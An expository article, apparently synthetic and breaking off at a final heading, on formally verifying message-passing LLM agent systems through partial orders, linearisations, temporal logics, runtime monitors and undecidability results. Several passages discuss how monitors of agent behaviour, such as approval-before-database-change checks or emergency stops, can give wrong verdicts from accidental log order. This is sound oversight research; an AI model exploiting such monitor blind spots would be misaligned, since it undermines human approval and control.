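# Verifying AI agents that exchange messages: partial orders of events or linearisations?

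## Executions as sequences and as partial orders

Many AI systems now consist of several language-model agents that divide a task and send each other messages. For example, one agent plans while others search the web, write code or run tests and then report back. In computer science, verification means showing that a system satisfies a stated requirement, such as "no agent changes the production database before a human has approved the change".

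Agents that exchange messages work at the same time, often on different machines, and many of their steps have no effect on each other. A single sequence, such as a log file, can record all the steps, but some of its order is accidental, and another run of the same exchange may produce a different sequence. A partial order puts one step before another only where an agent's own sequence of steps or a message between agents forces that order. Requirements, checking algorithms and monitoring programs exist for both descriptions, and it is not obvious which suits AI agents.

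### Events and "happened before"

The standard definition of the partial order comes from *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (Lamport, 1978). Lamport describes a distributed system as a collection of processes that exchange messages, where each process performs its events one after another. An event is one observable step of one process: a send, a receive, a local action or a choice between branches. Whoever models the system decides how much work counts as one step. Lamport allows anything from a single machine instruction to a whole subprogram, and for an AI agent one event might be an entire call to a language model. Messages travel through channels, usually one for each ordered pair of processes, and usually first-in-first-out.

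"Happened before" is the smallest relation that meets three conditions:

1. If a and b are events of the same process and a comes earlier, then a happened before b.
2. If a is the sending of a message and b is the receipt of that message, then a happened before b.
3. If a happened before b and b happened before c, then a happened before c.

This relation is the causal order. Two events are independent (Lamport's word is "concurrent") if neither precedes the other in this order. Lamport deliberately left clocks out of the definition, arguing that a specification must refer to events observable within the system and that real clocks are never perfectly accurate. If a happened before b, then a could have affected b, but it did not necessarily do so.

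People usually draw an execution as a diagram with one line per process and one arrow per message. In the restatement of Lamport's model in *Inductive Diagrams for Causal Reasoning* (Castello, Redmond and Kuper, 2024), two events are causally ordered exactly when a forward path along lines and arrows leads from one to the other. The International Telecommunication Union standardised one such notation, the message sequence chart (MSC), as Recommendation Z.120. As *Controllable-choice Message Sequence Graphs* (2012) defines it, a basic chart identifies a single finite execution of a message-passing system.

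An MSC is a finite set of events with two relations. One links each event to the next event on the same process, and the other links each send to its receive. The links must not form a cycle, and following any number of links of either kind gives the causal order. In *A Partial Order View of Message-Passing Communication Models*, Di Giusto, Ferré and colleagues (2022) also allow a send with no matching receive, which represents a message still in transit. A linearisation of an MSC is a sequence of all its events that respects the causal order, which they describe as "a possible scheduling of the events".

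### Six events, ten sequences

Suppose a planner sends a task to worker X and then one to worker Y. Each worker receives its task and sends a reply, and the replies are still in transit when the example ends.

| Event | Process | Step |
|---|---|---|
| p1 | planner | sends a task to X |
| p2 | planner | sends a task to Y |
| x1 | worker X | receives its task |
| x2 | worker X | sends a reply |
| y1 | worker Y | receives its task |
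| y2 | worker Y | sends a reply |

Every other event has p1 in its causal past, so p1 comes first in every linearisation. What remains is the chain p2, y1, y2 and the chain x1, x2, and no event of one chain precedes any event of the other. A linearisation is therefore a way of merging the two chains. Choosing which two of the five remaining positions go to X's events settles it, and there are ten such choices:

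```
p1 x1 x2 p2 y1 y2      p1 p2 x1 y1 x2 y2
p1 x1 p2 x2 y1 y2      p1 p2 x1 y1 y2 x2
p1 x1 p2 y1 x2 y2      p1 p2 y1 x1 x2 y2
p1 x1 p2 y1 y2 x2      p1 p2 y1 x1 y2 x2
p1 p2 x1 x2 y1 y2      p1 p2 y1 y2 x1 x2
```

More generally, if two processes perform n events each and exchange no messages, a linearisation is determined by which n of the 2n positions hold the first process's events. The number of linearisations is therefore the binomial coefficient (2n)!/(n!·n!), which is close to 4ⁿ/√(πn) for large n.

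| n events on each of two processes | Linearisations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 20 |
| 5 | 252 |
| 10 | 184,756 |
| 20 | 137,846,528,820 |

Adding a third process increases the number of linearisations further, to 756,756 for three processes with five independent events each. Communication reduces the number, because messages constrain the order of events. *Non-Sequential Theory of Distributed Systems* (Bollig and Gastin, 2019) gives an example in which a client and a server perform ten events between them. Messages constrain the order of most of those events, so the execution has only 9 linearisations, compared with 252 for two processes that perform five events each and exchange no messages.

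These figures somewhat overstate the work of checking. Many sequences pass through the same global states, and a program that records the states it has visited needs to explore each only once. Two independent processes with ten events each have 184,756 possible sequences but only 121 global states. The number of states is still exponential in the number of processes, though, and ten such processes have about 26 billion.

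A partial order still records the races that matter. If the planner in the example also receives both replies, their arrival order becomes part of the planner's own sequence of events. The two arrival orders therefore belong to different MSCs, with 19 linearisations if X's reply comes first and 15 if Y's does. The partial order leaves out only orderings that no process or message fixed. How much it leaves out depends on the channels. Di Giusto and colleagues define seven communication models as classes of MSCs. In their "mailbox" model, messages to one process arrive in the order they were sent, whoever sent them, so the worker whose reply arrives first must also have sent it first.

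### Automata and logics

An MSC describes one execution. To describe all the executions of a system, theorists mostly use the communicating finite-state machine (CFM). A CFM is a fixed set of finite automata, one per process, that exchange messages from a finite set through first-in-first-out channels. Each transition performs a local action, puts a message into a channel or takes the message at the front of one. Worker X, for instance, needs three states (waiting, task received and reply sent). In *It Is Easy to Be Wise After the Event*, Bollig, Fortin and Gastin (2018) say that CFMs are to MSCs what finite automata are to words, that is, to sequences. The automata are finite, but a channel can hold any number of messages, so the system can have infinitely many configurations. Di Giusto and colleagues note that tools such as the model checker SPIN avoid this by assuming a limit on the messages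 waiting in a channel.

Requirements need a language too. Linear temporal logic (LTL) has operators such as "next", "until", "always" and "eventually", and one judges an LTL formula on one sequence at a time. A typical pattern, which Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, use as an example, is "not p until init": nothing bad may happen before initialisation. In the planner example the formula

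¬y1 U x1

has the same shape. It requires that Y not receive its task until X has received one. Seven of the ten linearisations satisfy it and three violate it, although all ten are the same execution.

Monadic second-order logic (MSO) quantifies over events and over sets of events, and one can interpret it on sequences or on partial orders. On MSCs, a plain formula is

∀x (task(x) → ∃y (reply(y) ∧ x ≤ y))

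which requires that every receipt of a task have a reply in its causal future. Here ≤ is the causal order (with each event counted as preceding itself), and quantifying over sets is what allows MSO to define it from the basic links. The relation x ≤ y holds if y belongs to every set of events that contains x and that also contains, for each of its members, the next event on the same process and the matching receive. The planner example satisfies the formula, and no choice of linearisation enters into the matter.

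LTL has the advantage of being familiar, as it is the usual starting point for specifications on sequences. Over partial orders, according to *Gossiping in Message-Passing Systems* (2018), "there is no longer a canonical temporal logic", so a team that wants to state requirements on the causal order has to choose among several candidates.

### Checking before deployment and at run time

Before deployment, model checking decides by algorithm whether every execution of a system model satisfies a specification. A runtime monitor evaluates the specification on the current execution and can work without a model. Model checking is in principle much harder. Leucker and Schallhart point out that, for nondeterministic finite automata, deciding whether an automaton accepts a given word is NLOGSPACE-complete, while deciding whether one automaton's language contains another's, as model checking requires,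 is PSPACE-complete.

The monitor has only the beginning of an execution, so it cannot always decide whether a formula holds. Leucker and Schallhart therefore use three verdicts: true if every continuation satisfies the formula, false if none does, and inconclusive otherwise. For ¬y1 U x1, the verdict after p1 is inconclusive. It becomes true if x1 comes next and false if y1 arrives before x1.

If a modeller represents an unknown component by letting it do anything, the model may contain executions that cannot occur in reality. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, warns that a model-checking verdict over all the model's executions can then mislead. Model checking and runtime verification also work together, since an analysis before deployment can show that a monitor for some property exists and is correct.

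### Three separate choices

The choice between partial orders and linearisations involves three design decisions, and much of the confusion about it comes from treating them as one.

A requirement can refer to positions in a sequence or to the causal order. Bollig and Gastin argue for the causal order, on the grounds that a distributed system cannot enforce an order between independent events. In their example, a device reports "on" or "off" to a lamp through two relays, and the lamp must follow the device's latest status. If the requirement is stated over sequences, it needs an extra clause about which status messages a relay has already forwarded, because the latest message in the sequence may have no causal connection with the lamp. The clause is unnecessary if "latest" means latest in the causal order. The argument is persuasive for requirements about information and permission, but weaker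 where real time matters, for example when two agents that have exchanged no messages must not use the same account simultaneously.

**Which executions an algorithm explores.** An algorithm can process sequences even if the requirement concerns the causal order. In the planner example, the MSO formula above has the same answer for all ten sequences, so a program needs to read only one. In *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026), formulas refer to the causal past, but the proof that a monitor evaluates them correctly fixes one arbitrary linearisation and goes through it event by event. Conversely, a tool that accepts LTL can skip many interleavings if it can establish that they don't affect whether the formula holds.

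When worker X sends its reply, its causal past consists of p1 and x1. No information about p2 has reached X, even if a central log lists p2 several lines earlier. A monitor that runs within X can use only this causal past, which vector clocks (lists of counters attached to messages) can track. A monitor that reads a complete log afterwards can use more. A central observer may still get the causal order wrong. Lamport describes a scheduler that grants requests in the order they arrive. Process P1 sends it a request and then sends a message to P2, which responds by sending the scheduler a request of its own. If P2's request arrives first, the arrival order contradicts the causal order. The same can happen when an orchestrating agent logs messages as they arrive.

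### Language-model agents as processes

These definitions do not require a process to be predictable. A language model's output may differ from one call to the next, but its sends and receives are still events. In *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026) build a programming framework, ZipperGen, that separates these events from the model's outputs. They treat every model call, tool call and human input as an opaque function whose result has a known type but an unknown value, and reason only about the messages around it.

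In one example, a planning agent writes a plan and decides whether it needs review. That decision is a choice event, and each outcome leads to its own MSC. If the plan needs review, it goes to a human reviewer and to an executor, and an orchestrator waits for both the critique and the result before finalising. One can prove that the critique lies in the causal past of the final step without assuming anything about what the model writes, but not that the critique is any good. The review and the execution are independent events, so someone reading a log that lists the review first could wrongly conclude that the plan had to be reviewed before it could be executed.

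How well the older theory applies to AI agents is partly an empirical question. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) identifies four properties that teams of language models share with distributed systems: each member works from local context, members communicate by messages, they run concurrently, and they can fail. The paper also lists mismatches. Agents write to each other in natural language, which is ambiguous, and their failures are often errors of meaning, whereas the classical theory deals with crashes and lost messages. Because an agent's context varies in length, results about CFMs apply only after someone has reduced the agent's behaviour to finitely many states and its messages to finitely many kinds.

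In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured this unpredictability. They collected 536 failed runs of three agent frameworks (AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One) and reran the same tasks from the start with the model's temperature, which controls random variation, set to zero. Only 67.97% of the reruns reproduced the original failure. Feeding the recorded model and tool results back in up to a chosen point raised the figure to 80.78%. Their recording tool stores a graph of dependencies between events and, separately, the order in which the events occurred, because the graph may permit several orders. The graph's edges represent data and control dependencies, so it is close to Lamport's causal order but not identical to it.

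## What each kind of specification can express

An LTL formula can hold on some linearisations of an execution and fail on others, as ¬y1 U x1 does in the planner example. This can happen with only two independent events. If agent A performs a, agent B performs b and they exchange no messages, the formula ¬b U a ("no b until a") holds on the linearisation ab and fails on ba.

The "next" operator depends on the order of events in a log, which is often accidental. In *Hyper Partial Order Logic*, Bérard, Haar and Hélouët (2018) give the example X(a ∧ X b), where X means "next". This formula does not pick out the executions in which a happened before b, because it also holds if a and b are independent and a merely comes first in the sequence.

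Some specification languages leave out "next" for a different reason. Merz explains in *Formal specification and verification* that Lamport designed the Temporal Logic of Actions so that adding or removing steps that change nothing visible cannot affect whether a formula holds. An engineer can then add internal steps to a design and still compare it with the more abstract specification. But a formula without "next" can still depend on the order of independent events. The formula ¬b U a, for example, is true of ab and false of ba. Repeating events can turn ab into aab or abb, but not into ba.

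### Closure under reordering

The key property of a set of sequences is closure under reordering, which means that swapping two neighbouring independent events never takes a sequence out of the set. Neighbouring events are independent if they belong to different processes and are not a send and its matching receive. Such swaps can turn any linearisation of an MSC into any other, by moving the event that should come first to the front one swap at a time, then doing the same for each later position. An LTL formula is therefore closed if, for every MSC, it holds on all the linearisations or on none.

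"Eventually a" is closed. The formula ¬b U a is not closed in general, but it is if a and b belong to the same process, because no swap can then change their order. Even when they belong to different processes, the formula is harmless in a system where messages always force a to precede b.

Bollig and Gastin connect closure with what a distributed system can enforce. Their example of a requirement that is not closed uses the device, relays and lamp from their lecture notes. The device reports to relay 1 and relay 2 reports to the lamp, in strict alternation, and nobody else communicates. A finite automaton can check this on a sequence. But the two pairs never exchange a message, so nothing can keep them in step. If one adds all the reorderings, the requirement becomes "equally many reports of each kind", which no finite automaton can check. Conversely, a theorem that Zielonka proved in 1987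 guarantees that a deterministic finite-state distributed protocol exists for every regular requirement that is closed. (Communication in this setting is by handshake, with sender and receiver acting together.)

### "Obey the latest order"

Closure rules out requirements that depend on how the log happened to order concurrent events. Another objection to sequences is that some sensible requirements cannot be stated over them. For this reason, Gastin and Aiswarya argued in *Reasoning about Distributed Systems* (2014) that specifications should be about graphs of events. In their example, a remote control p switches a device r on and off. Each command goes through one of two relays, q1 or q2, either of which may be slow. The device should obey the latest command.

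One of their executions has 22 events. Leaving out the relays' own events, the remote and the device do the following:

```
remote:  on, send to q2;  off, send to q1;  on, send to q2;  off, send to q1
device:  receive from q2, on;  receive from q2, on;  receive from q1, off
```

In the sequence Gastin and Aiswarya show, the remote gives all four orders before the device first acts. The device's three actions compare with those orders as follows.

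| Device's action | Last order earlier in the sequence | Last order in the action's causal past |
|---|---|---|
| Switches on (event 12) | off | on |
| Switches on (event 20) | off | on |
| Switches off (event 22) | off | on |

The device was right both times it switched on, because no news of a later "off" had reached it. It was wrong to switch off at the end, because the message from q1 carried the remote's second order and the device had already received the third. Someone who takes "latest" to mean latest in the sequence gets all three verdicts wrong.

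In first-order logic on the causal order, the requirement is

∀z ( r(z) ∧ on(z) → ∃y ( p(y) ∧ y < z ∧ ∀x ( p(x) ∧ x < z → x ≤ y ) ∧ ∃x ( next(x, y) ∧ on(x) ) ) )

Here z is any event at which the device switches on, and y is the remote's latest event in the causal past of z. The remote always gives an order and then sends it, so y is a send, and next(x, y) makes x the event just before it, which is the order. A second formula with "off" in place of "on" covers switching off, and the execution above violates this second formula.

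Gastin and Aiswarya also give a temporal version:

G ( r ∧ on → Latest_p Y_p on )

G means "at every event", Latest_p moves to the latest event of p in the causal past, and Y_p ("yesterday") moves one event back on p.

### Why plain sequences fall short, and when they don't

According to Gastin and Aiswarya, no MSO formula on plain sequences expresses this requirement. MSO formulas on sequences have the same expressive power as finite automata, which cannot store enough information about an unbounded channel to match each receive with its send.

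A counting argument shows that no finite automaton can check whether the device was right to switch on. Suppose the remote gives n "off" orders through q1 and n "on" orders through q2, mixed in some order, before either relay receives anything. Then k of the "off" orders and j of the "on" orders reach the device, and it switches on. The remaining messages arrive afterwards and the device ignores them. Switching on was correct exactly if the remote gave the jth "on" after the kth "off". For any two different mixtures, some choice of k and j leads to different answers, so the automaton must be in a different state after each mixture. It therefore needs at least (2n)!/(n!·n!) states, a number that grows without limit as n increases. Writing the content of each message into the log would not help.

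The obstacle disappears if no channel ever holds more than B messages. We can then number the sends on each channel 1, 2, …, B, 1, 2, … and number its receives in the same way. Each receive matches the most recent earlier send with the same number, because another send with that number before the receive would have put B + 1 messages in the channel. MSO can express this numbering by quantifying over sets of events, so we can use it to define the causal order and then reuse the first-order formula unchanged. This works on every linearisation if the bound is universal, but only on the linearisations that respect the bound if it is existential.

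This also explains why Bollig and Gastin could use sequences to state a similar requirement for their lamp, though with an awkward extra clause. They assumed handshake communication, so no message was ever waiting.

Plain sequences do not link sends to their receives. If a log gives every message an identifier, and the specification language can follow the link from a send to its receive, one can recover the whole causal order from the sequence. A similar problem arises in a single sequential program. Gastin and Aiswarya consider a server with nested procedure calls that must answer the right client. MSO on plain sequences cannot express this requirement either, but adding an edge from each call to its return makes it easy to express. Their argument is strong against logs that omit such links, but much weaker against sequences in general.

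### Peled's temporal logic

First-order formulas with four quantifiers are unpleasant to write, which is why people want a temporal logic. An early one for MSCs is TLC⁻, which Peled (2000), in *Specification and Verification of Message Sequence Charts*, obtained by simplifying an older logic called TLC. One evaluates a formula at an event. Its syntax is

φ ::= true | false | p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | φ ∨ φ | ∃○φ | ∀○φ | φ U φ | φ R φ

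where p is a basic property of an event. The operators follow the immediate links of the causal order. An event has at most two immediate successors: the next event on its process and, if it is a send, the matching receive.

- ∃○φ holds if at least one immediate successor satisfies φ, and ∀○φ if all of them do.
- φ U ψ holds if some path of immediate links leads to an event that satisfies ψ, and every earlier event on the path satisfies φ.
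- φ R ψ is the dual of "until", that is, ¬(¬φ U ¬ψ).
- F φ abbreviates true U φ ("somewhere in the causal future"), and G φ abbreviates false R φ ("everywhere in the causal future").

Peled's examples include G(req → F ack), which requires an acknowledgement in the causal future of every request, and G(recA → ∃○ sendB), which requires an agent that has received A to send B immediately. "Next" (○) causes no problem here because it refers to the next event on a process or the receipt of a message, not to the next line of a log.

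In one example execution, a planner sends a task to workers X and Y. Y replies and the planner receives the reply, but X never replies. The formula G(task → F reply) has the same form in LTL and in TLC⁻, where "task" marks the receipt of a task and "reply" the sending of a reply. The execution has five linearisations. In three of them, X receives its task before Y replies, and the LTL formula holds because Y's reply counts as an answer to X's task. In TLC⁻, the formula correctly fails when evaluated at the planner's first send, because one path ends at X's receipt, which has no reply in its causal future.

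Peled left out some of TLC's operators, including "concurrent with". The formula ¬F(tranA ∧ F(tranB ∧ F tranA)) is meant to prevent transaction B from interfering with transaction A, and it does so by forbidding any event of B that lies causally between two events of A. If B's events are independent of A's, the formula holds even if both agents are overwriting copies of the same file. Without the missing operators, one has to model the file as a separate process to catch that conflict, so that reads and writes become ordered events.

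### Propositional dynamic logic

TLC⁻ has no operators for the past, which makes permissions hard to express. Suppose an executor receives a task from a planner and an approval from a human, and then changes a database. The obvious TLC⁻ formula, evaluated at the start, is ¬(¬approval U change). It is true only if every causal path to the change passes through the approval. The path from the planner through the executor doesn't, so the formula is false even though the human approved.

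Bollig, Kuske and Meinecke (2010), in *Propositional Dynamic Logic for Message-Passing Systems*, offer a richer logic, usually abbreviated PDL. It has two kinds of expression that refer to each other, path expressions π and local formulas α:

π ::= proc | msg | {α} | π ; π | π + π | π*

α ::= true | σ | α ∨ α | ¬α | ⟨π⟩α | ⟨π⟩⁻¹α

The path proc moves to the next event on the same process, and msg moves from a send to its receive. The test {α} stays at the current event and succeeds if α holds there. A semicolon joins two paths, + offers a choice between them, and * repeats a path zero or more times. The symbol σ stands for a type of event. The formula ⟨π⟩α holds at an event if some path of form π leads forward to an event that satisfies α, and ⟨π⟩⁻¹α does the same backwards. Eα requires α at some event of the MSC, Aα requires it at every event, and one can combine these with "and" and "or".

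If the event types include approvals and changes, the permission becomes

A ( change → ⟨(proc + msg)*⟩⁻¹ approval )

In the example, evaluation starts at the change. One step back along proc leads to the executor's receipt of the approval, if that was the executor's previous event. From there, one step back along msg leads to the event where the human sent it, and perhaps one more step along proc leads to the approval. The star allows any combination of these steps, so the formula holds at the change. It also holds at every other event, because none of them is a change. If the human approves but the message is still in transit when the executor makes the change, no backward path connects the change to the approval, and the formula fails whichever of the two events the log lists first.

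The path can also be more specific, as when Bollig and colleagues use ⟨proc* ; msg ; proc* ; msg⟩ to express that one process can reach another with exactly two messages. Peled's φ U ψ becomes ⟨({φ} ; (proc + msg))*⟩ψ, so PDL includes TLC⁻. A star can also repeat a block that contains exactly two sends, so PDL can require an even number of messages from one agent to another, which TLC⁻ cannot express.

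Neither logic is the standard one. For instance, *Gossiping in Message-Passing Systems* describes an operator by Thiagarajan that jumps to the first event of a chosen process outside the current event's past. In *Local logics for traces*, Walukiewicz showed that even a µ-calculus, a modal logic with recursive definitions, cannot express everything MSO can on one kind of partial order. However, in *It Is Easy to Be Wise After the Event*, Bollig and colleagues proved that a star-free version of PDL can express everything in first-order logic with "happened before", including "obey the latest order".

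More expressive power is not always an advantage, because it can let one write clear requirements on the partial order that no finite-state agents could implement exactly. Every formula of the 2010 version of PDL has a CFM that accepts exactly the MSCs that satisfy it. This is not true of MSO, or of PDL with an added operator for the intersection of two paths. Bollig and Gastin prove it for MSO using executions of two processes that encode two n × n grids of letters, and a formula that requires the grids to be equal. With two letters there are 2^(n²) possible grids. A machine with s local states can carry information from one grid to the other only through 2n events, which allows at most s^(2n) combinations of states, too few to distinguish all the grids when n is large.

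### What sequences preserve

A partial order is the intersection of its linearisations. Event a comes before event b in every linearisation if a happened before b, and in only some of them if the two are independent. The full set of linearisations therefore loses no information, as long as each receive can be matched to its send. First-in-first-out channels guarantee this. With an unordered channel, two identical sends followed by two identical receives fit two different graphs, as Bollig and Gastin point out.

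LTL formulas that are not closed are more useful in model checking than the example with a and b suggests, because a model checker checks whether every sequence of the system satisfies the formula. If the model generates all linearisations, and a and b each occur once in every execution, then ¬b U a passes exactly when a happened before b in every execution. The LTL version of "every task gets a reply" would fail for the planner whose worker X never answers, since two of the five linearisations violate it. The risk of missing a fault is greatest when somebody evaluates such a formula on a single recorded log, because the timing of that run can hide the fault. Peled objects to using such formulas even for model checking, finding it unintuitive that linearisations of one execution can disagree.

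Not every system generates all linearisations. *On the Impact of the Communication Model on Realisability* (2025) treats doing so as a property of a communication model, which holds if, for each of the model's executions, every linearisation of the corresponding MSC also belongs to the model. Separate first-in-first-out channels have this property, but the mailbox model does not. When the planner receives worker X's reply before worker Y's, Y sends its reply first in 4 of the 19 linearisations, and a mailbox rules those out. "Happened before" omits this order between the two sends because no chain of messages connects them, but a specification on sequences can use it.

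### Lamport's preference for global states

The most influential defence of sequences comes from Lamport, who also introduced the partial order. Lamport (2015), in *The Computer Science of Concurrency*, compares the two views on a producer that puts items into a buffer and a consumer that takes them out. If the buffer has room for three items, the causal constraints are that the ith item must go in before it comes out and must come out before item i + 3 goes in. Lamport regards this partial order as the single "real" execution and the infinitely many sequences as artefacts of the model.

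Yet Lamport recommends reasoning about sequences of global states, because they support invariants, conditions that are true in every reachable state. For a buffer of size N the invariant is

Len(buf) ≤ N ∧ Input = out ∘ buf ∘ in

where ∘ joins sequences, "in" is the input still to be read, "buf" is the buffer and "out" is the output so far. To prove it, one checks the initial state and then each kind of step. At the start everything is in "in". The producer moves an item from the front of "in" to the end of "buf", and the consumer moves one from the front of "buf" to the end of "out", so the joined sequence never changes. The producer acts only if the buffer has room, so the length never exceeds N. Nobody has to consider how the steps interleave.

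Lamport accepts that a distributed system has no unique global state at a given moment, but he doesn't think this rules out reasoning about global states. A set of events that includes the causal past of each of its members (a consistent cut) defines a possible global state. Two such states might not both occur in any one sequence, but an invariant is true in all of them, so it doesn't matter which one we regard as the current state.

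Merz recounts that Lamport also developed a proof method based on two relations between operations, "precedes" and "may affect", but felt that it did not scale as well as reasoning about global states. In a passage from his hyperbook, quoted in the forum post *Philosophical point*, Lamport reports that in more than 35 years of writing concurrent algorithms, he found reasoning about behaviours unreliable for the more complicated algorithms.

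I think this testimony deserves weight because it comes from a very experienced practitioner, but it is not a controlled comparison. It also concerns states versus events more than total versus partial orders. An LTL formula about the order of sends and receives is also about events, so it would have some of the same difficulty. Lamport acknowledges an exception in *Critique of the Lake Arrowhead Three*. Serialisability, the requirement that concurrent database transactions have the same effect as some sequential order, is easiest to state on histories of events. Reasoning about states then requires an extra variable that records the history, which Lamport found "philosophically unappealing".

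The remote switch is a similar case. If the remote numbers its orders and each message carries the number, we can state the requirement as an invariant that the device's setting matches the highest-numbered order it has received after each of its actions. This works on sequences despite the result about MSO because the state can hold arbitrarily large numbers. Bollig and Gastin use such timestamps to make their lamp behave correctly. They add that no finite-state controller can achieve this in the original architecture, though one exists if the receiver immediately acknowledges every message.

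### Sets of interleavings as a compromise

Katz and Peled tried to combine the two views in *Interleaving set temporal logic* (1987). Its models are sets of sets of sequences. Each inner set contains the interleavings of one partial order, and different inner sets represent different choices by the processes. If the planner receives both replies, for example, the 19 sequences in which X's reply arrives first form one inner set, and the 15 in which Y's arrives first form another. An LTL model checker works with only the 34 sequences and has no record of which belong together.

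With this grouping, a specification can state that a global state is possible in every execution. In the planner example, with both replies still in transit, there are ten linearisations. Three pass through a state in which X has replied and Y has not yet received its task, and one passes through a state in which Y has replied and X has not yet received its task. No linearisation contains both states, although both are possible in the same execution. Specifying algorithms for global snapshots, in which processes record their local states without stopping the system, requires this kind of statement. The recorded global state may never have occurred in the actual order of events, but it occurs in some linearisation of the same partial order. Katz and Peled name snapshots as a property that existing temporal logics could not describe.

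Their logic retains global states, which Lamport values, and still separates concurrency from choice. They also prove theorems about when a property established for some interleavings must hold for all of them. Later checking algorithms use this idea. But the logic needs a more complicated kind of model, in which a formula is no longer about one sequence or one graph.

Some security requirements cannot be expressed in LTL or in a logic that examines one partial order at a time. Bérard and colleagues consider non-interference, which requires that an observer of public events be unable to tell whether a secret event has occurred. Whether an execution is acceptable then depends on which other executions look the same to the observer. In one of their examples, a system has two executions with the same public events a and b, but a precedes b in one and the events are independent in the other.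 An observer who sees causal links can distinguish the executions and learn about the secret event, while an observer who sees only the sequence ab cannot. Choosing between partial orders and linearisations therefore also means choosing what an attacker is assumed to observe.

### Questions that expressiveness leaves open

Even if a theorem shows that a logic can express "obey the latest order", its users may want a different requirement. In the execution above, the device correctly switches on at event 20, ten events after the remote ordered it off. That is reasonable for a lamp. But if "off" is an emergency stop for an agent that is deleting files, the owner needs a limit on how long the order may take to arrive. Neither the causal order nor an untimed sequence includes delivery times.

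Another difficulty is that the PDL formula for permissions accepts any event labelled "approval" in the causal past of a change, even if the human was approving an earlier change or a language model misread an ambiguous sentence as approval. One can add identifiers for individual changes, but somebody still has to decide which messages count as approving which change.

These results also don't show which formulas people write correctly, or how much computation it takes to check them. Causal formulas suit permissions, but an invariant on global states is a more natural choice if a team is mainly worried about a budget that several agents share.

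## What cannot be decided when channels are unbounded

Although a CFM consists of finite automata, a program cannot check it by exploring all its states when channels are unbounded, because the automata can use the channels as memory. In *On Communicating Finite-State Machines*, Brand and Zafiropulo (1983) concluded that no algorithm can decide in general whether a process will ever be able to receive a given message in a given state, or whether a CFM can deadlock.

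The argument relies on the halting problem, which is that no algorithm can decide for every Turing machine whether it eventually halts. A Turing machine has finitely many control states and a head that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. Brand and Zafiropulo use the channels as the tape. Their article only sketches the proof, but *High-Level Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Fortin and Gastin, 2025) works out a construction of this kind for two processes.

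### Two automata and a tape

One can write a configuration of a Turing machine as a string, with the control state just before the symbol under the head. For example, ▷ 1 s _ means that the machine is in state s and its head is on the blank after the 1, where ▷ marks the left end of the tape. A single step affects only the control state and the symbols on either side of it. If the machine in state s reads b, writes c and enters state t, then a s b becomes t a c if the head moves left and a c t if it moves right.

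Slightly simplified, the two processes p and q work as follows:

1. p picks some number of blanks and sends q the initial configuration, one symbol per message, followed by an end marker #.
2. q sends the symbols back in order, but always holds on to the latest one until it has seen the next. If the next symbol is a control state, q also reads the symbol after it and sends the three symbols that result from the machine's step.
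3. p returns each symbol to q unchanged, ready for the next step.
4. If p receives the halting state h, it enters a special state called "halted".

Take a machine that starts in s0, writes a 1, moves right and enters s1, then writes another 1, moves left and halts. If p picks two blanks, the processes exchange these messages:

| Round | p sends to q | q sends to p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ▷ s0 _ _ # | ▷ 1 s1 _ # |
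| 2 | ▷ 1 s1 _ # | ▷ h 1 1 # |

If p picks only one blank, q reads # where there should be a tape symbol in the second round, and the run gets stuck. A computation that halts uses finitely many tape cells, so some number of blanks is enough. If the machine never halts, p cannot reach "halted" with any number of blanks. Thus p can reach "halted" if and only if the Turing machine halts, and an algorithm for reachability in CFMs would solve the halting problem.

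Neither process stores more than three symbols. All other symbols are in transit in the channels, which keep them in order because they are first-in-first-out. The construction requires that information can travel in a circle or by two routes. Brand and Zafiropulo note that the problem is solvable for two processes if only one channel is unbounded, but not for three or more, since a third process can relay messages around the unbounded channel.

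Every real channel has a finite capacity, but Brand and Zafiropulo argue that this capacity may be too large to be of any use in the analysis. For example, a channel with room for 20 messages of four kinds can have about 1.5 trillion different contents. Researchers have instead looked for restricted classes of systems that an algorithm can check. Suresh and Yoshida (2025), in *Unreliability in Practical Subclasses of Communicating Systems*, point out that for two such classes, both with working tools, decidability depends on channels that never fail.

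Some verification is also possible even when the problem is undecidable. A program that explores longer and longer executions will eventually find a bad state if one is reachable, but no program can confirm safety for every system that is safe. A person may still be able to prove a particular system safe, for instance with an invariant like the one Lamport used for the buffer.

### Why partial orders do not help

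Reachability is a special case of model checking. Suppose p performs an event of type "halt" when it enters the state "halted". The requirement that this never happen is G ¬halt in LTL, A ¬halt in PDL and ∀x ¬halt(x) in first-order logic. All linearisations of an MSC contain the same events, so the three formulas always have the same truth value. Any specification language that can forbid one type of event therefore makes model checking of CFMs undecidable, whether its formulas are about sequences or partial orders. As a partial order, an MSC omits the order of independent events, but it keeps the order of messages within each channel, which is where the simulation stores its data.

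Questions about a formula can be undecidable even without an automaton. The simplest is whether any execution satisfies the formula, which a team would want to know before trying to build a system to meet it. Meenakshi and Ramanujam proved such questions undecidable on Lamport diagrams, which are partial orders very similar to MSCs. Bollig and colleagues note in their work on PDL that this holds "even for very restrictive temporal logics", and the results carry over to MSCs.

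*Temporal reasoning about messages* (Ramanujam, 2007) starts with a weak logic in which "next" and "until" follow only one agent's own events, and a further operator leads from the receipt of a message back to the sender's state. This logic can express the requirement that agent 1 not make a certain move before it has heard "OK" from agent 2, and an algorithm can decide whether its formulas are satisfiable. Satisfiability becomes undecidable once "next" and "until" can also refer to the future of other agents. TLC⁻ and PDL both have operators that follow a message forwards in this way. First-order logic is undecidable too, even for formulas with only two variables.

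These proofs depend on first-in-first-out delivery. According to Ramanujam, the two-variable fragment becomes decidable if messages can overtake each other, though the known method requires extremely large computing resources. Full first-order logic remains undecidable.

Organising the communication into rounds does not necessarily make verification decidable either. Ramanujam divides an execution into layers, each with at least one event of every agent, and considers two restrictions. One limits the number of events in a layer, and the other requires agents to receive each message in the layer in which it was sent. For a temporal logic that describes the layers and their sequence, satisfiability is undecidable under either restriction alone but decidable under both. It is also decidable if the layers are limited in size and each message arrives within a fixed number of layers.

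A similar result holds for "weakly synchronous" systems, whose executions split into phases in which all sends can come before all receives. Earlier work showed that reachability is undecidable for such systems with four or more processes, and *Weakly synchronous systems with three machines are Turing powerful* (2023) extends this to three.

### MSC graphs that may have no execution

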